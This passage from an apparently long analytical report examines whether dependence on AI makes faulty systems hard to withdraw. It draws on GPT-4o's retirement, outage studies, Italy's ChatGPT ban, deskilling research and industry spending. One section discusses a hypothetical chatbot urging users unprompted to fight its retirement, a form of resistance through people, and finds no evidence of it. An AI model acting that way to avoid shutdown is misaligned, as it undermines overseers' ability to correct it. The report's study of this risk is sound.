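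It can also obstruct reform. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models mid-conversation when the subject was sensitive or emotional, whichever model the user had chosen. Of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand, 21 percent opposed this or other changes to how the model behaved. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 improved on GPT-4o partly by reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. A member of its technical staff posted that GPT-4o was "insufficiently aligned" and that he hoped it would die soon. The users most attached to GPT-4o were defending some of the qualities that OpenAI regarded as faults.

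This is worse than the ordinary difficulty of switching systems in one respect. A hospital with a bad scheduling system knows the system is bad, even if it can't afford to replace it, but a person who enjoys a model's flattery may not see it as a fault and will resent the correction. Correction depends on someone noticing the problem, and this kind of fault makes some of the people best placed to notice it less likely to do so.

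So far, though, users attached to a model have had little power to block its withdrawal. The protesters could delay OpenAI, which wanted their subscriptions, but only for six months. They had no authority over the company and could reach the model only through its servers. Jedlička imagined people with AI companions joining a political bloc that defends the industry. That would be more serious, because elected officials would have to consider them even if a company didn't. Much would depend on how many people were attached to the model. One user in a thousand is easy to overrule, but it would be politically difficult to remove a model that a quarter of the population regarded as a friend, even after clear evidence of harm.

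### Does a model that pleases its users resist removal?

Deliberate resistance means that an AI system acts to prevent its own shutdown or modification, and GPT-4o doesn't fit that definition. It took no known action to prevent its own retirement, and its popularity was no more a form of resistance than that of a local hospital whose patients march against its closure. The comparison is imperfect, though, because developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. This rewards whatever people like, and in GPT-4o's case the resulting manner won the model defenders. Someone could reasonably ask whether the model's lack of intent matters if the result is the same.

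Whether a model resists matters because a resisting system can plan against its own removal, while GPT-4o's charm was the same before and after OpenAI announced its withdrawal. OpenAI could therefore learn from its failed attempt in August, adjust the successor models, give notice and try again. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o became harder to remove in the meantime.

The distinction is less reassuring over several generations of models. After the August protest, OpenAI deliberately made later models warmer. It had a good commercial reason, and warmth isn't the same as flattery or unhealthy reliance. But if companies regularly keep the traits that users fight for, training and competition will select for models that people defend. Such models could become common without any of them having a goal of survival, and without the models or their makers trying to prevent correction. Kulveit and colleagues'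 argument depends on this mechanism, in which the market reproduces a fault in each successor. One round of it at a single company is only weak evidence that it happens.

A chatbot that helps draft a petition against its retirement because a user asked is doing its ordinary job. If it tells lonely users, unprompted, that they should fight to save it, then it is resisting through people, at least if it does so because that keeps it running. Users' posts would look much the same in both cases. Neither study examined what GPT-4o had told its users, so neither can rule out this kind of resistance, although nothing in them suggests it. Checking would require the conversations, particularly those in which the user had not mentioned retirement.

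It seems right to count attachment as dependence, though part of the remedy lies in training. Compensation and spare staff don't help someone who has lost a companion. A developer worried about this has to act before people become attached, by training its models to encourage less reliance, and it loses some popularity by doing so.

### From one model to AI as a class

These cases count against a simple version of the dependence argument, in which reliance on a model soon makes it impossible to remove. The US military replaced a model that many of its staff considered the best available in seven months, during a war. OpenAI retired GPT-4o, a model that people loved. Dependence delayed both replacements and led OpenAI to reverse course once, but it didn't prevent either one. The two cases probably exaggerate the difficulty of replacing a model, because they became famous through conflict.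 OpenAI retired several other models from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o, and thought that only GPT-4o needed a special explanation.

These two attempts are poor evidence about what would happen if all the leading models shared a fault. The Pentagon could obey the order to withdraw Claude because three other companies were ready to supply models, and GPT-4o's users could switch to GPT-5.2. Without those substitutes, the military would have had to do all of Claude's work with spreadsheets, as a few of its staff did for some of it. It could probably have managed in 2026, slowly and with some disruption to its operations, because Claude mostly summarized information and the analysts who had done that work before were still there. This does not show what would happen after fifteen years of use, when most analysts would never have worked without AI.

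Both withdrawals also had an unusually clear chain of command. OpenAI ran GPT-4o on its own servers and could end access for everyone on a chosen date. The Pentagon could order its staff and contractors to stop using a model, and threaten their jobs and contracts if they refused. A class of AI systems that thousands of organizations run, some of them on downloaded copies, has no single owner who could set a date, so withdrawing it would be more like phasing out fossil fuels than LIBOR.

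The effect of going without AI entirely is also hard to estimate by comparing one model with another. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a private subscription to Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on the government's unclassified systems. Those systems also have AI, but it lacks the connections needed to read email or run as an agent. This is one person's rough impression, and it exaggerates the difference for most kinds of work. It also compares two ways of using AI, whereas estimating the effect of a shutdown requires comparing either of them with no AI at all. A department that moves straight from one supplier to the next does not have to learn how large that difference is.

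## What outages and a national ban reveal about dependence

An outage makes people work without an AI system for a few hours, at a time they didn't choose. Researchers can compare what these people produce that day with what they produce on ordinary days. This is more informative than studying people who gave up the tool voluntarily, who tend to do it when they need it least, or people who never adopted it, who may have different skills or different work. The timing of outages isn't perfectly random, though. Some services fail because too many people are using them, so outages may be more common on busy days.

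### Building trading programs and running them

Wenbin Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a registry of AI outages from status pages, engineers' reports and news. It covers 5,868 incidents at 30 providers from January 2025 to October 2026. Seventeen of the providers make their own AI models, and the rest host models or supply coding tools, cloud computing and similar services. The model makers had 709 disruptions that affected software developers and lasted one to 24 hours, averaging about 3.6 hours. In roughly one hour out of seven, at least one of the 17 was having such a disruption.

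Wu used the registry to study people who run automated trading programs on Ethereum, a public ledger that can also store and run software. Many of these programs profit from price differences between exchanges (arbitrage). Others trade both just before and just after somebody else's order. Ethereum records when an account releases a new program and every trade the program makes, so Wu could measure separately whether traders need AI to build their software and whether the software needs AI to run.

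The main analysis relates the number of accounts releasing a new trading program each day to the hours of disruption at Anthropic or OpenAI on that day and the previous three days. It controls for the day of the week and the month. The first five rows of the table give the estimated effect of an eight-hour disruption, where 1 is the normal rate. The last row compares hours with and without an outage at any of the 17 model makers.

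| Activity | When | Ratio to normal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts releasing a new trading program | Day of the outage | 0.67 | 0.49 to 0.92 |
| | One day later | 0.82 | 0.57 to 1.17 |
| | Two days later | 0.66 | 0.51 to 0.86 |
| | Three days later | 1.23 | 0.90 to 1.69 |
| Accounts releasing any lasting program | Day of the outage | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.05 |
| Arbitrage trades by existing programs | During outage hours | 0.99 | 0.96 to 1.02 |

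Releases of trading programs fall by a third on the day of the outage and again two days later. Wu suggests that the outage delays both programs in final testing and earlier-stage programs that would have been ready two days later. The delayed work then appears three days after the outage, although the interval for that day is also consistent with no rebound. Over the four days, the traders release about 15 percent fewer programs than usual, or roughly 60 percent of one normal day's output, but the true loss could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than a full day's output. Most outages do less damage than the table suggests because they are shorter. In the same model, a four-hour outage reduces that day's releases to about 82 percent of normal.

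The same accounts kept releasing other kinds of software at nearly their usual rate, so a general problem with Ethereum is unlikely to explain the drop. The drop also remains after adjusting for cloud failures on the same day. But the result is weaker in hourly data. Releases fell to 0.68 of normal during OpenAI outages, but only to 0.96 (interval 0.67 to 1.38) when Wu counted outages at all 17 model makers. Traders may have switched to another company's model, or many of the outages may have hit models they didn't use. Ethereum doesn't record which AI services anyone pays for, so the data can't show whether either explanation is right.

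Programs already in use mostly kept trading as before, with two exceptions. On Base, a faster network built on top of Ethereum, arbitrage trades were about 5 percent lower during OpenAI outages, though not during outages in general. Liquidations, in which a program repays part of a borrower's debt in return for discounted collateral, ran at between a quarter and a half of their usual rate. Wu does not explain this shortfall. Liquidations come in bursts when prices fall, and in some comparisons they were already low before the outage began, so coincidence seems more likely than dependence on AI.

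Trading programs on Ethereum can run without AI because cloud-based AI models are too slow to make their trading decisions. Ethereum adds a new batch of transactions every twelve seconds, and a program has to decide within milliseconds to win a trade, but a request to a cloud-based model takes several seconds. Other businesses don't have this constraint, so their software can depend on AI while it runs. A hospital's scheduling software would keep working through an AI outage if staff had only used AI to write it, but not if it relied on an AI model to draw up each day's schedule.

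Depending on AI to build software is a less urgent problem for correction because existing software gives people time to find another way to work. But shutting down a model also leaves the programs it helped write running. If those programs contain a harmful fault, the shutdown doesn't stop the harm, and it removes the tool people would have used to repair them. This is a practical case of Sienicki and Sienicki's distinction between stopping a component and stopping the process it belongs to.

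The registry also offers a rough test of whether dependence is growing. The number of accounts doing arbitrage roughly quadrupled between late 2024 and the third quarter of 2026, which Wu attributes partly to AI making code easier to write. Some of the newcomers may never have built such a program without AI. Even so, releases fell about as much on the day of an outage in 2026 as in 2025, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a large change in either direction.

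### Investors who ask ChatGPT before they trade

People who consult AI while deciding what to buy depend on it differently from those who used it last month to write a trading program. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, found that trading in US stocks fell during ChatGPT outages. Singapore Management University, where Cheng teaches, reports a drop of roughly 6 percent during eight major outages between February and August 2023.

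With only eight outages, one could have coincided with a quiet afternoon on the stock market by chance. Two findings make that explanation less likely. The decline was larger for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors would have had the most to ask ChatGPT about. Xiaoxue He's *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* also found a similar drop of 5.6 percent in the trading volume of retail investors, individuals who trade for themselves. The study compared five-minute intervals inside and outside outages, and a placebo test showed no significant effect.

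The direction of the effect is therefore fairly believable, though its size is less certain. Trading fell by 6 percent, so about 94 percent of it continued. Cheng and colleagues interpret the missing trades as ones that would have drawn on information, since prices also moved less during outages. Investors who wanted to trade could usually wait until ChatGPT came back, so a few hours of lower volume is weak evidence of how well they could invest without it.

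### Support workers who kept some of the gain

Using AI can also leave people better able to work without it. Wu cites a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) in which customer-support workers resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour when an AI assistant suggested replies for their text chats. New and less skilled workers gained the most, while the most skilled gained nothing.

The assistant sometimes went down for a few minutes to a few hours. In outages about a month after workers started using it, they were hardly faster than before. After three months, they handled chats faster than they used to even during an outage, but only if they had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the beginning.

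These estimates are noisy. Taken literally, they imply that chats were even shorter during outages than when the assistant was working, presumably because different customers happened to write in. They are evidence that workers had learned something, but they are too imprecise to show how much of the gain workers kept.

Wu considers this consistent with the trading results. However, traders released fewer programs when AI was down, while experienced support workers carried on, probably partly because they had never handed over the job. They read each suggestion, used fewer than half, and saw how the customer reacted, which is a reasonable way to learn. Someone who asks AI for a finished program gets much less practice. Whether AI builds or erodes people's ability to work without it may therefore depend on how they use it, although a few months is too short to show whether skills fade over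 years.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy had a longer interruption. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered a stop to ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI disabled access in the country. OpenAI restored access four weeks later, after responding to the concerns. The ban was more like a real shutdown than a short outage is, because users didn't know in advance how long it would last.

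*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with users in Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organization, the share releasing software on a given day fell by about 1.2 percentage points in the first two business days of the ban, half the normal 2.4 percent. The best-known finding about the ban, that it halved the output of Italian programmers, is based on this drop in releases. Broader measures of these users' output showed no clear change.

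The same economists then replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and the main result disappeared. The new paper covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days before and after the ban. It found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output, although Italians closed about a third fewer issues, which are reports of bugs or requests for changes. Less experienced users became more productive. The share who contributed on a given day rose from about 23 to 25 percent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down, or that it was simply a distraction.

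Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over sixteen weeks that included the whole ban. Productivity in Italy, which they measured by counting new projects, code changes and proposals, fell by 6.4 percent. It fell by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users with the newest accounts, while more experienced users showed no significant change. Italians also started using fewer new programming languages, though the evidence for this is weaker. Overall productivity returned to its earlier level after the ban, but the newest users had not fully recovered four weeks later.

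Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days are too short to show how a ban affects software development, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the largest drop in their own data, about 8 percent, came in the first week. The two teams also measured different things. Kreitmeir and Raschky mainly measured whether a user did anything on a given day, while Bonabi's team counted how much each user did in a week. The "less experienced" group in the 2024 paper also includes accounts up to six years old, which means that many of its members were not beginners.

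The longer study is probably the better guide to the ban as a whole. Its margin of error puts the average loss between about 2 and 10 percent, which is noticeable but far less than half. The loss per ChatGPT user must have been larger, since the average includes people who never used it. If a quarter of these programmers used it, for example, a 6.4 percent loss overall would mean an average loss of about 26 percent among users.

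The ban affected financial analysts as well as programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues found in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the ban than foreign analysts covering the same Italian companies. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell Italian shares also widened, mainly for companies that few analysts and institutions followed.

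All of these figures may understate the effect of losing ChatGPT, because the ban was easy to get around. Within days, Italians were searching much more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country. GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that completes code as a programmer types, was also still available. Bonabi and colleagues found declines of about 5 percent in projects whose programming languages Copilot fully supported and 8.5 percent in projects whose languages it didn't. They treat these as similar and conclude that few people switched to Copilot. Some switching would produce a difference in this direction, but the difference is too small to prove that it happened.

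The use of VPNs to get around Italy's ban shows that many people were unwilling to give up ChatGPT even though it was only four months old, but not that a government would be unable to stop them. OpenAI blocked Italian users by location, which a VPN can get around, but a VPN wouldn't help if a company switched off the model itself. The ban also achieved some correction, since OpenAI dealt with the regulator's objections within a month and people got the service back.

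A similar ban today would probably be much more disruptive. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were incorrect. Current models are far more reliable, take on much larger tasks, and have many more users. The Italian studies can show how people react to a sudden withdrawal, but their percentages are out of date.

### Services that fail together

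On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare made ChatGPT, Claude, the social network X and many other services unavailable to many of their users. Cloudflare is a company that websites pay to protect and speed up their traffic. Its engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which doubled the size of a file that its servers use to recognize automated visitors. The file then exceeded a limit in the servers' software and crashed it. Cloudflare restored most traffic in about three hours and everything in about six.

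People couldn't reach the AI models, though the models hadn't broken. Anyone who kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once, even though different companies make them. Many of Cloudflare's customers also couldn't log in to the control panel they would have used to route their traffic around the fault, because the login page relied on another Cloudflare service that had failed. A fallback is not much use if it needs the broken system to start, and companies may not discover that dependence until an outage.

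Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a shared weakness from a cascade, in which one system's failure causes another's. The AI services had a shared weakness; ChatGPT's failure didn't cause Claude's. Using several AI companies doesn't solve this problem unless those companies also use different suppliers.

In Wu's registry, problems at model makers' cloud providers were the most common stated cause of disruptions, accounting for 27 percent of those with a stated cause. Faulty updates or settings accounted for 20 percent and overload for 19 percent. But 95 percent of the companies' status reports give no cause. If the same proportion holds for the 709 disruptions that affected developers, the 27 percent represents only about ten incidents.

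Those figures show failures reaching AI companies from their suppliers. They don't measure how far the damage spreads among the AI companies' own customers, which matters more for the argument that tight coupling could make a shutdown catastrophic. The trading data are one measured case in which the damage mostly stopped. AI outages delayed the release of new programs, but programs already on Ethereum kept trading because they didn't need the AI companies to run. The websites affected by the Cloudflare failure, by contrast, needed Cloudflare for every visit.

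### Why a pause costs less than a permanent stop

Outages make dependence on AI look milder than it is. Most last a few hours, and people can cope by waiting. A trader releases a program on Friday instead of Tuesday, and an investor trades in the afternoon. Waiting would not help either of them if the shutdown were permanent. People can also use a competitor's model while their own is down, but not if the shutdown is due to a fault that all the models share.

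In another respect, outages exaggerate dependence, because a planned withdrawal would give people time to prepare and an outage doesn't. In the earlier stopping condition, *b* is the benefit of the system over the best fallback, and *S* is the one-off cost of building a better fallback. An outage gives a glimpse of *b* when the fallback is poorly organized, but reveals almost nothing about *S*.

Some effects of losing AI coding tools would appear only after weeks or months. Exchanges on Ethereum keep changing, so traders have to keep rewriting their programs to compete. The fifty most active accounts make about two thirds of the trades but release under 2 percent of the new programs, so an eight-hour delay in building programs hardly affects the market. If the tools disappeared for good, existing programs would gradually become outdated, and traders would have to find people who could update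 them by hand. The same would happen to any company that relies on AI to maintain its software. Its systems might run well on the first day without AI and fail months later, when something they depend on changes and nobody on the staff knows how to adapt them.

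## Experiments and clinical data on working without AI

A company that lost AI for good would need people who could still do the work, and AI can reduce this fallback capacity in three ways. The first is skill loss, where people get worse at a task they could once do because they lack practice. The second is missed learning, where people who trained with AI never become able to do the task alone. The third is reorganized work, where people still have the skill, but their deadlines, staffing and habits all assume that AI is available. For example, an accountant may know how to balance the books but have five times as many clients as anyone could serve by hand. Retraining would help with skill loss, but it would not reduce this accountant's workload.

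### Endoscopists who had worked with AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) guides a camera through the large intestine to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it only on some days. They compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 that the same 19 endoscopists did without AI in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6 percentage points, from 28.4 to 22.4 percent (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 points). These doctors had nearly 28 years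 of experience on average.

However, the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, also rose at the same time, from 795 to 1,382, because Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022 and the centers took more patients off their waiting lists. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. He also questioned whether people with so much experience could lose a skill in three months.

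The study's own figures give more reasons to doubt that skill loss caused the drop in unaided detection. With the AI on, the endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3 percent of colonoscopies, which was also lower than their rate before AI was introduced. A busier schedule or a change in patients could lower both rates. Skill loss explains the drop with AI less easily, because the AI should make up for some of what doctors miss, though that drop is small enough that it could be due to chance. Detection also fell most at the center where it had been highest, as one would expect if that center's earlier rate had been partly luck.

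The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. In a letter, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who work with AI may get less practice spotting growths and pay more attention to other parts of the examination, such as inspecting blind spots and judging which growths matter. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

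*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The Norwegian team counted colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, whether or not it was an adenoma, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

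| | Before AI | AI in use, colonoscopies with it | AI in use, colonoscopies without it | After AI was gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% | No data |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | No data | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | No data | 36.3% |

Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the periods before and after AI. In the later period, the odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times the earlier odds for experienced doctors (interval 0.76 to 1.12) and 1.03 times for the others (0.79 to 1.34). The figures are adjusted for differences among doctors but not among patients. The Polish figure, 0.70, lies outside both intervals, but both are wide enough to include a moderate loss. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may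 fade once the AI is gone. That would make correction easier, because a shutdown would itself start the recovery.

The Norwegian trial is a weak test of dependence among the experienced doctors because the AI hadn't improved their detection and they may have largely ignored it. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies after the AI was removed, so their results are noisy.

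A three-year study of 53 endoscopists who did 4,712 colonoscopies, described in *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), also found no decline. Those who had started with high detection rates kept improving at unaided colonoscopy, and the rest showed no significant change. Doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss. In *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura's team says that the studies on this question differ too much in length, participants and method to allow definite conclusions.

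A large, lasting loss of skill among practicing endoscopists therefore looks unlikely, at least over a few months or years. But all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, and the AI only marked possible polyps on a screen they were already watching. Skills fade much more when people stop using them. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which performance fell by about 1.4 standard deviations after a year of nonuse. After a drop that large, the average person would do worse than about 92 percent of people fresh from training. Cognitive skills decayed about twice as fast as physical ones. Someone who hands whole tasks to an AI agent is closer to nonuse than a doctor who uses a polyp detector.

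### Learning with AI, then working without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the earliest large trial of whether students learn less when they use AI, held in a Turkish high school in the fall of 2023. While practicing mathematics, some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, and others used a tutor version with instructions meant to protect learning. The trial covered nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classrooms over four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Practice grades rose by 48 percent with the ordinary chatbot and 127 percent with the tutor. After access ended, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 percent lower than those who had never had AI, while the tutor largely avoided this harm. But four sessions are a small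 part of a school year, and students might have used AI differently once they knew how badly it had prepared them.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 working programmers with at least a year's experience in Python to complete two tasks with Trio, a software library that none of them had used. Half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010), and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill people would most need if they had to take over software that AI had written.

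It isn't clear how much this would matter in a shutdown. Participants took the quiz right after a single session of at most 35 minutes. They received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, so they had little reason to learn the library. A programmer who needed Trio a month later could presumably still learn it. Scores also varied widely with how people used the assistant. Seven people who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent, while four who had it write everything averaged 39 percent. These groups are tiny and participants chose their own approach, so the better learners may have been more interested. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger loss with AI agents, which leave the user less to think about.

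Their pilot studies also showed, incidentally, that many participants, like the Italians who used VPNs, would not give up AI just because somebody told them to. On one recruitment platform, about 35 percent of the participants told to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did after a stricter warning.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments with 1,222 Americans recruited online. The AI group solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given GPT-5 the answers, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning and set three more problems. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

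| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved after using AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass that test by copying. They dropped 43 of 163 people in the control group and only 6 of 191 in the AI group. In the second experiment, they avoided this problem by testing everyone before introducing the AI. The gap shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.20 standard deviations (interval 0.03 to 0.36), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The reading experiment found a larger effect of 0.42 standard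 deviations, but it had fewer participants and a wider interval (0.11 to 0.73).

The people with AI had missed eleven problems' worth of practice, or had got used to not trying, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. They wouldn't have forgotten how to add fractions in ten minutes. Liu and colleagues present their results as cognitive evidence for gradual disempowerment, but fifteen minutes of arithmetic is weak support for such a broad claim. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the effect would last until the next day or build up over years.

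In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates in a supervised room study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it, with or without AI. By contrast, the students who'd had AI did better on an unaided test immediately afterward, and a smaller gain remained a week later. The gain lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them, although students again chose how to use it. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had done coursework with AI showed a lasting drop in performance.

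The essay and fraction results conflict less than they seem to. In the essay trial, AI saved students time on writing, so they spent more time reading, and the test covered what they had read. In the fraction experiments, AI did exactly the task that the test measured. As with the customer-support workers, the outcome may therefore depend on how much of the practice AI takes over. Polyp detectors take over fairly little, since the doctor still operates the camera. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than doctors who had trained without it, but the study compared only six people.

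### People who had planned on having AI

In a preregistered laboratory experiment in 2026, 71 undergraduates at a university in the American Midwest did timed verbal, quantitative and writing tasks. Some had no AI, some had ChatGPT throughout, and some expected ChatGPT but lost it to a fake technical fault. In preliminary results, the students who lost ChatGPT wrote less and took longer than those who had never expected it. Random assignment should have made the groups about equally able, and the students hadn't had time to lose any skill, so the difference probably came from having counted on help or from irritation at the fault. The size of the effect is very uncertain because each group had only roughly 24 students.

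The researchers then let students revise their answers with what they called an advanced AI model, but it gave wrong answers. The students who had lost access to ChatGPT were more likely to accept its wrong answers. If this happens outside the laboratory, people who have just lost a faulty AI system may trust its replacement too readily.

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea, most of them students, to work without chatbots for four days and to write a diary entry whenever they wanted to use one. Participants postponed or abandoned tasks and settled for rougher writing. They found web searches laborious and hesitated to ask other people for help, for fear of bothering them. But several said that they understood their own reasoning better and that the work felt like theirs again. With less time to spare,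 some got a clearer sense of which tasks were central to their profession.

The study had no comparison group, and Oh and colleagues chose people for their dependence on AI. Participants also knew that the withdrawal would end after four days, so postponing work was sensible. Oh and colleagues argue that the difficulties show how work has adapted to AI rather than a decline in skill. This fits the postponed tasks but not the statement by all ten participants that AI had held back their skills. One called himself "a developer who can't even catch a bug", and another said she would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT.

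### A different remedy for each effect

Skill loss is a reason to practice regularly without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI off and separately measure performance with and without it. Measuring matters because people may not notice that they have lost a skill. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), an interview study, quotes someone who had forgotten how to set up a basic data table in the statistics language R and discovered this only when the AI tool failed. Practice takes time, and patients may get worse care during AI-off periods if the AI helps.

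AI-off days do little for people who never learned the task, because they have no skill to refresh. They need to be taught, preferably before they start to rely on AI. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls the risk of never learning a skill "never-skilling" and recommends training that preserves clinicians' hands-on judgment. Changing how the AI teaches may also help. In *Beyond Access* (2026), a study of undergraduate statistics, students with guided AI scored about 14 points higher on an unaided final exam than students with unrestricted AI or students with no AI. However, the margins of error were wide enough that guided AI may have had no benefit.

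Practice and teaching don't solve the problem of work that has been reorganized around AI. If competent staff handle twice as many cases with AI as they could without it, an office that loses the AI needs more people, longer deadlines, or a decision about which cases to drop. It also needs instructions for doing the work by hand and occasional drills to check whether those instructions still work. The diary participants worked out their priorities while they were without AI, but a hospital or a power company would do better to settle them beforehand.

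### Whether an institution could recover

Almost all of this evidence concerns individuals, as the review *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) also points out. An institution can be in better or worse shape than tests of its staff suggest. Suppose a department of 30 people uses AI to do work that would take 60 people without it, and each of the 30 has lost a fifth of their unaided ability. Tests would show a 20 percent loss, but the department could do only 40 percent of its work without AI. Retraining everyone to their old standard would raise this to 50 percent, and the department would still have to hire more people or do less work.

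Institutions, unlike individuals, can also give the hardest cases to whoever is still good at them, bring back retired staff, or have a few experts teach the rest. A department in which most people have forgotten a task may recover quickly if three or four remember it well, especially since people generally relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. Average scores in an experiment can't show whether a few people have kept the skill.

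A hospital that shuts down a faulty AI system can recruit doctors who kept their skills from other hospitals, but not if all the hospitals have to shut their systems down at once. Hospitals could train new doctors instead, but Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need roughly 325 to 540 colonoscopies to reach adequate detection rates, depending on the patients' sex. At ten a week, that takes about seven months to a year, if enough experienced doctors are left to supervise. This delay adds to the one-time disruption of stopping, and patients who need a colonoscopy in the meantime may have to choose between the faulty system and a long wait.

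## Political and legal power to order a stop

A hospital can decide on its own to stop using an AI system, but stopping a system that thousands of organizations use takes a government, a court or the company that runs it. Dependence can make all three less likely to act, because it gives powerful people a reason to oppose the stop and judges a lawful reason to refuse to order it.

### What the largest companies stand to lose

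By late October 2026, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, mostly on data centers and what goes into them, by Bloomberg's count. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) attributes over $1 trillion of this to Alphabet, nearly eight times its level a year earlier, and over $800 billion to Meta. Leases that have not yet begun make up $1.3 trillion of the total, and some run for 30 years. The companies report these figures differently, and the total includes some unrelated items, such as Amazon's content deals. A separate Morgan Stanley analysis found that seven companies had roughly $3 trillion in commitments off their balance sheets, plus about $770 billion in debt and leases on their balance sheets, according to Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026).

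These commitments give companies a stronger reason to resist a shutdown than the money they have already spent. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have put $1.1 trillion into AI infrastructure since 2023, according to Tom's Hardware's *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (2026), but that money is spent whether or not their AI is shut down. A company with a 30-year lease owes rent every year, even if the AI in the building earns nothing. If it had to shut its AI down, it would lose the income and still owe the rent. Alphabet and Meta are already spending more cash than they bring in.

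Still, the $3 trillion does not measure what a shutdown would cost society, because the rent is income for landlords and some of the buildings could run other software. The commitments give these companies a very strong reason to oppose the withdrawal of all AI, but not much reason to defend one faulty model, since the same chips can run a different one.

The AI industry spends some of its money on elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes most state regulation of AI, started in August 2025 with commitments of over $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others. Its first announced target for 2026 was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group that backs candidates who favor AI safeguards. The industry is therefore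 divided, at least on moderate regulation.

These are early pledges, not totals for the campaign, and they don't show that the money changed any votes. They are also weak evidence of how the industry would react to a real threat of shutdown. The companies could afford to spend far more, since $100 million is one thirty-thousandth of $3 trillion.

### Voters who blocked data centers

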